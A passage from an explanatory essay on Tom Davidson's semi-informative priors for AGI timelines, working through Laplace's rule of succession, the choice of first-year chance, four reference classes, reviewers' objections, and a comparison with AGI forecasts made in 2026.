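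He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no higher cost. His answer is a prior, a starting probability that other evidence can raise or lower. He named his reference classes and published the number he took from each, which few of the forecasters discussed so far have done.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Using the share of past days, as Reichenbach recommended, gives 100 per cent after three sunrises, which is far too confident. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first day every value of that chance is equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then

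(N + 1) / (N + 2),

or 80 per cent after three. It is as if the observer had already seen one sunrise and one failure before starting to count.

For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and by the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and 16/81, or 20 per cent, over the 16 years to the end of 2036.

The same rule gives less plausible results than 20 per cent when applied in 1956, when it would have put the chance of AGI at 50 per cent in the first year and 91 per cent within ten years. The ten-year figure rises to 99 per cent if each trial is a month instead of a year, and falls to 83 per cent if each trial is two years. The rule goes wrong because only past failures lower its estimates, though anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year.

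### Starting from a lower probability

Davidson kept the method but replaced the first-year chance of 1/2 with 1/k, where k can be any number above 1. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(k + n). To find the chance over m years, multiply the chances of failure:

(k + n − 1)/(k + n) × (k + n)/(k + n + 1) × … × (k + n + m − 2)/(k + n + m − 1).

Nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success is

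m / (k − 1 + n + m).

With n = 64 and m = 16, the results are as follows.

| First-year chance | Years of work for an even chance, as seen from 1956 | AGI between 2021 and 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.5% |

In the formula, k − 1 and n have the same effect, so a forecaster who chooses k = 300 reasons as if 299 years of failure had come before the 64 real ones. The forecast of 4.2 per cent is therefore low mainly because of the choice of k, and much less because of the actual history of AI research.

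A further setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If k is 100, then 50 failed years reduce the yearly chance to 1/150 under one setting, 1/600 under another and 1/105 under a third. Davidson thought the drop to 1/600 too large and the drop to 1/105 too small for someone with so little idea of how hard AGI is. Within the range he preferred, the setting has little effect, and with k = 300 it can lower the result for 2036 from 4.2 to 3.6 per cent.

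If AGI has still not arrived at the end of 2026, n will be 70 and m will be 10. With k = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 will then be 10/379, or 2.6 per cent. The figure falls even though AI improved a lot in those six years, which the method does not take into account. It uses only the fact that AGI has not arrived, so a year in which AI systems learned to write software counts as much as a year in which nothing happened. Most of the fall comes from having six fewer years left. For a full 16 years from the end of 2026, the chance would be 4.16 per cent, almost the same as before.

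### Four reference classes

To choose k, Davidson asked what first-year chance would suit AGI if it were a typical member of each of four classes.

| Reference class | Members | First-year chance | Reason for including AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Building AGI is a central aim of AI research, and most experts think it possible |
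| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | AGI is one of them |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in all of history | Below 1/130 | AGI might have a similar effect |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Conjectures in a study by AI Impacts | About 1/170 | Both are hard research problems, though he doubted that they are much alike |

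He thought the ambitious technologies were the most relevant class. His cautious estimate was a 25 per cent chance that such a project would succeed within 100 years, and his optimistic estimate was 50 per cent within 50 years.

The projects under way in 2020 are a check on the method. Applying a high first-year chance to every field with a grand aim would predict very many transformative inventions. Davidson expected fewer than one every twenty years from the ten projects together, which limits the chance for any one of them. The two historical transformations also limit the chance of AGI, because AGI can't be more likely than a transformative development of some kind.

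The conjectures have the best data and, in his view, the least relevance. He combined the four classes by judgement and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He called all the arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

### When to start counting, and what to count

The starting date matters less than one might expect. With k = 300, the probability for 2036 is 4.8 per cent if the count starts in 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy roughly the computing power of a human brain. It is 2.3 per cent if the count starts in 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent thought as a system of symbols.

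Someone could start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. That gives an estimate of 0.2 per cent, but it treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by the technological progress made in it, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 years, and the estimate rose to 3.1 per cent.

The definition of a trial makes more difference. Calendar years don't reflect how many people are working on AI, so he also tried defining a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. The American research workforce grew by about 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2014. AI research, judging by its published papers, has been growing by about 11 per cent a year, which means roughly two and a half times as many trials a year. The estimate only about doubles, from 4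 to about 8 per cent, because there have also been more failed trials.

In a third version, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the most computation that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. This has grown much faster than the number of researchers, and the central estimate rises to 15 per cent. But this version requires a guess about future spending. Davidson gave equal weight to a largest training run of $100 million by 2036 and one of $100 billion. (GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had cost about $4.6 million.)

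It also requires a guess about how much computation AGI needs. He based some of his estimates on the computation a brain performs in 30 years, about 10^24 operations, and others on the computation all animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10^41. The isolated forecaster he imagined was not supposed to know such things, and he admitted that using them departed somewhat from the spirit of the exercise. His highest figures therefore depend partly on inside-view evidence.

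### How he reached 8 per cent

Davidson then combined the three ways of counting, with some weight on the possibility that AGI can never be built.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year chance | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researchers' time | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
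| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high estimate also puts 80 per cent of its weight on a late start, which removes most of the past failures from the count.

These weights are for 1956, and the years of failure since then change them. Suppose someone began with equal confidence in first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. The chance of getting through 64 years without AGI is 12 per cent on the first, 61 per cent on the second and 94 per cent on the third. By 2020, the weights should therefore have moved from a third each to about 7, 36 and 56 per cent. Failure reduces high initial estimates much more than low ones.

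Davidson's isolated forecaster can't look at an AI system and see that it is nowhere near AGI. He suggested that anyone who could rule out AGI before 2026 by looking at AI systems should also count the years through 2025 as failures. That lowers his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8 to 4.6 per cent, which is a better figure to use now.

### Testing the four classes

The ambitious technologies fail the selection test because all 11 examples succeeded. Taken at face value, a median of 75 years means an even chance of success within 75 years, so k would be 76 and the probability for 2036 about 10 per cent. Davidson knew about this bias and tried to allow for it in his cautious estimate. With k = 300, a project has only a 20 per cent chance of success in its first 75 years. Getting that rate from his list would require adding about 16 projects that never succeeded. That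 may be a sensible allowance, but nobody has counted the failures.

He proposed a better test himself, which was to collect the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and see how his method would have done. Such a list could include failures, because people in 1920 did not know which technologies would work.

The ten projects of 2020 pass the selection test, but their outcomes are unknown, so he based the limit on what he expected to happen. The two historical transformations are on the list because of their effects, so they can't show what share of inventions transform society. He used them only to estimate how often such transformations happen over the whole course of technological progress, and counting the successes is legitimate for that purpose. But two events give a very uncertain rate. The class of conjectures does best, because AI Impacts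 did not choose them for their difficulty and its estimate accounts for the unsolved ones.

The conjectures do worst on the spread test. They resemble each other far more than any of them resembles AGI, which may need many separate advances in software and hardware. The ambitious technologies come from fields as different as medicine and transport, so AGI fits easily among them, but so would almost any large research project.

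In the rival-class test, the cautious estimate from ambitious technologies gives 4.2 per cent for 2036, and the conjectures give 6.4 per cent. These figures are close, but his full range for ambitious technologies, from 1/3000 to 1/50, gives 0.5 to 12 per cent. The choice of classes also affects how much their agreement is worth. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his shorter account of the work, explains that he deliberately looked for some classes that suggest high probabilities and some that suggest low ones. This protects against one-sidedness, but it also means that an estimate in the middle of the set is partly a result of how he chose the classes.

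Reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and very hard ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, cheaply turning lead into gold and flying to the Moon. Of these ambitions, only flying to the Moon has been achieved, and it took a very long time. Davidson would give most such ambitions a lower chance of success in the first year, an earlier start date and a higher probability of being impossible. He argued that AGI differs because a serious field is working on it, most experts think it feasible, and humans prove that general intelligence is possible. These are good reasons to put AGI in a more hopeful class than alchemy, but they come from the inside view.

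### Objections and replies

Alan Hájek, who had argued that every interpretation of probability faces the reference class problem, reviewed the report with Jeremy Strasser. In his reply, Davidson discussed the objection that research is not a series of independent attempts with the same chance of success. Later work builds on earlier work, and AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, yet the formula gives the first year the highest chance of success.

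He answered by building models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. In these models the yearly chance of AGI is close to zero at first, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25 per cent, the same as with k = 300. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2 to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and to 6.9 per cent with a hundred, because the models move probability from the early years to later ones.

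This is a good answer only for someone who has no idea how many of the achievements remain. If three independent achievements are still missing after 64 years of trying, and each has the 20 per cent chance that Laplace's rule gives, the chance of getting all three by 2036 is only 0.8 per cent. A sceptic who can name three such gaps has a strong argument, provided the gaps are independent and one advance wouldn't close them all.

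A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the model by the research group Epoch AI, objected that AGI research has no clear-cut "first trial", so the probability of success on that trial is meaningless and the model useless. The objection is fair if someone has to guess that probability directly, but Davidson mostly worked it out from the chance of success over a longer period, such as 25 per cent within a century. The forecast is then almost the same whether the century is divided into years or months. The 25 per cent still has to be justified by the reference classes.

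Another reviewer, Hanson (2020), began *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions clearly at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout. The version of the report published three months later has a table of the main inputs in its summary and an online tool for changing them, so readers can find the assumptions quickly, although they still have to decide whether to believe them.

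### Did naming the classes remove the judgement?

Davidson's forecast still relied on judgement, though naming the classes made that judgement easier to see. He chose the classes, decided how relevant each was and set the final weights by intuition. He also sometimes adjusted an input because the resulting forecast seemed unreasonable.

Because the forecast states its reference classes, readers can say exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks AGI is more like a mathematical conjecture can set k to 170 and see that the estimate for 2036 changes by about two percentage points. The choice between counting years and counting computation matters much more, since it can change the central estimate from 4 to 15 per cent.

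The formula also tests a common sceptical argument, that AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon because people have tried to build it for so long without success. With Laplace's generous starting point, 64 years of failure still leave a 20 per cent chance of AGI in the next 16 years. To lower that to 1 per cent with trials of one year, k has to be about 1,500. Someone in 1956 would then have had to think that AGI had only an even chance of arriving within about 1,500 years of work. A sceptic may have good reasons to think so, but they have to come from something other than the 64 years of failure. This conclusion is more useful than the 8 per cent because it doesn't depend on the four classes.

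### Forecasts made in 2026

Other forecasters use the evidence that Davidson left out, and most of them expect AGI much sooner. Their dates refer to different events, however.

| Forecast | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, central estimate (2021) | Programs do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
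| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | A system passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | A system passes a harder set of tests | October 2032 |

The Institute's figures come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), which is based on a survey conducted in April and May 2026. The 80 per cent figure is the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Metaculus dates come from its list of AGI questions in July 2026, when each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters.

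The AI Futures Project relies heavily on the trend in time horizons. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The group's earlier range of two to ten years was for AI that can get around most barriers to adoption. Such a system might still fail Davidson's test because it costs too much or lacks some rare human skill.

The forecasts for 2100 are the easiest to compare, because the date is the same and both definitions require AI to match people across nearly all mental work. The experts' 80 per cent gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour, and Davidson's 20 per cent gives odds of 4 to 1 against. To move from 20 to 80 per cent, a forecaster would need evidence 16 times as likely to appear if AGI is coming this century as if it is not.

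Metaculus's forecast requires a larger update. Its median for the first general AI system implies a chance above 50 per cent by 2036. Moving to that forecast from the 2.6 per cent that the simple formula gives at the end of 2026 would take evidence at least 37 times as likely if such a system is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Moving from 4.6 per cent would take evidence about 21 times as likely. Part of the gap may come from the definitions, since a system could pass a fixed set of tests without being able to do every job.

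### How to update the prior

The odds rule for learning from experts' forecasts works here too. Suppose you think, to use invented numbers, that AI as capable as today's would have a 60 per cent chance of existing by now if AGI is going to arrive by 2036, but only a 6 per cent chance if it isn't. The existence of today's AI then multiplies your odds by ten, which raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 2.6 per cent to 21 per cent. If you think such AI would probably exist either way, the estimate hardly changes.

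In 2021, Davidson expected the state of AI to lower the estimate for the next few years, because no system could run a company or do scientific research. Surveys of experts gave higher probabilities than his, which was a reason to raise the estimate. He thought economic history could support either change, because income per person in the United States had grown steadily for 150 years, while some models of world output over a longer period predict much faster growth this century. AI's limitations are now a weaker reason to lower the estimate, because AI companies use their own models in research.

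Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Growth in computation is already part of the 8 per cent, so it should not raise the estimate again. Experts and Metaculus forecasters have seen the same benchmark results and probably the same METR chart. Someone who updates on the chart, then on the experts and then on Metaculus may be counting the chart three times.

The prior matters less as other evidence gets better. Davidson pointed out that nobody needs a prior to predict the release of the next iPhone after Apple has announced the date. When people can measure how far a technology has come and how fast it is improving, as they could with the number of transistors on a chip, they should extend the trend instead. METR tries to measure this for AI with time horizons, but nobody knows how long an AI's time horizon would have to be for it to count as AGI.
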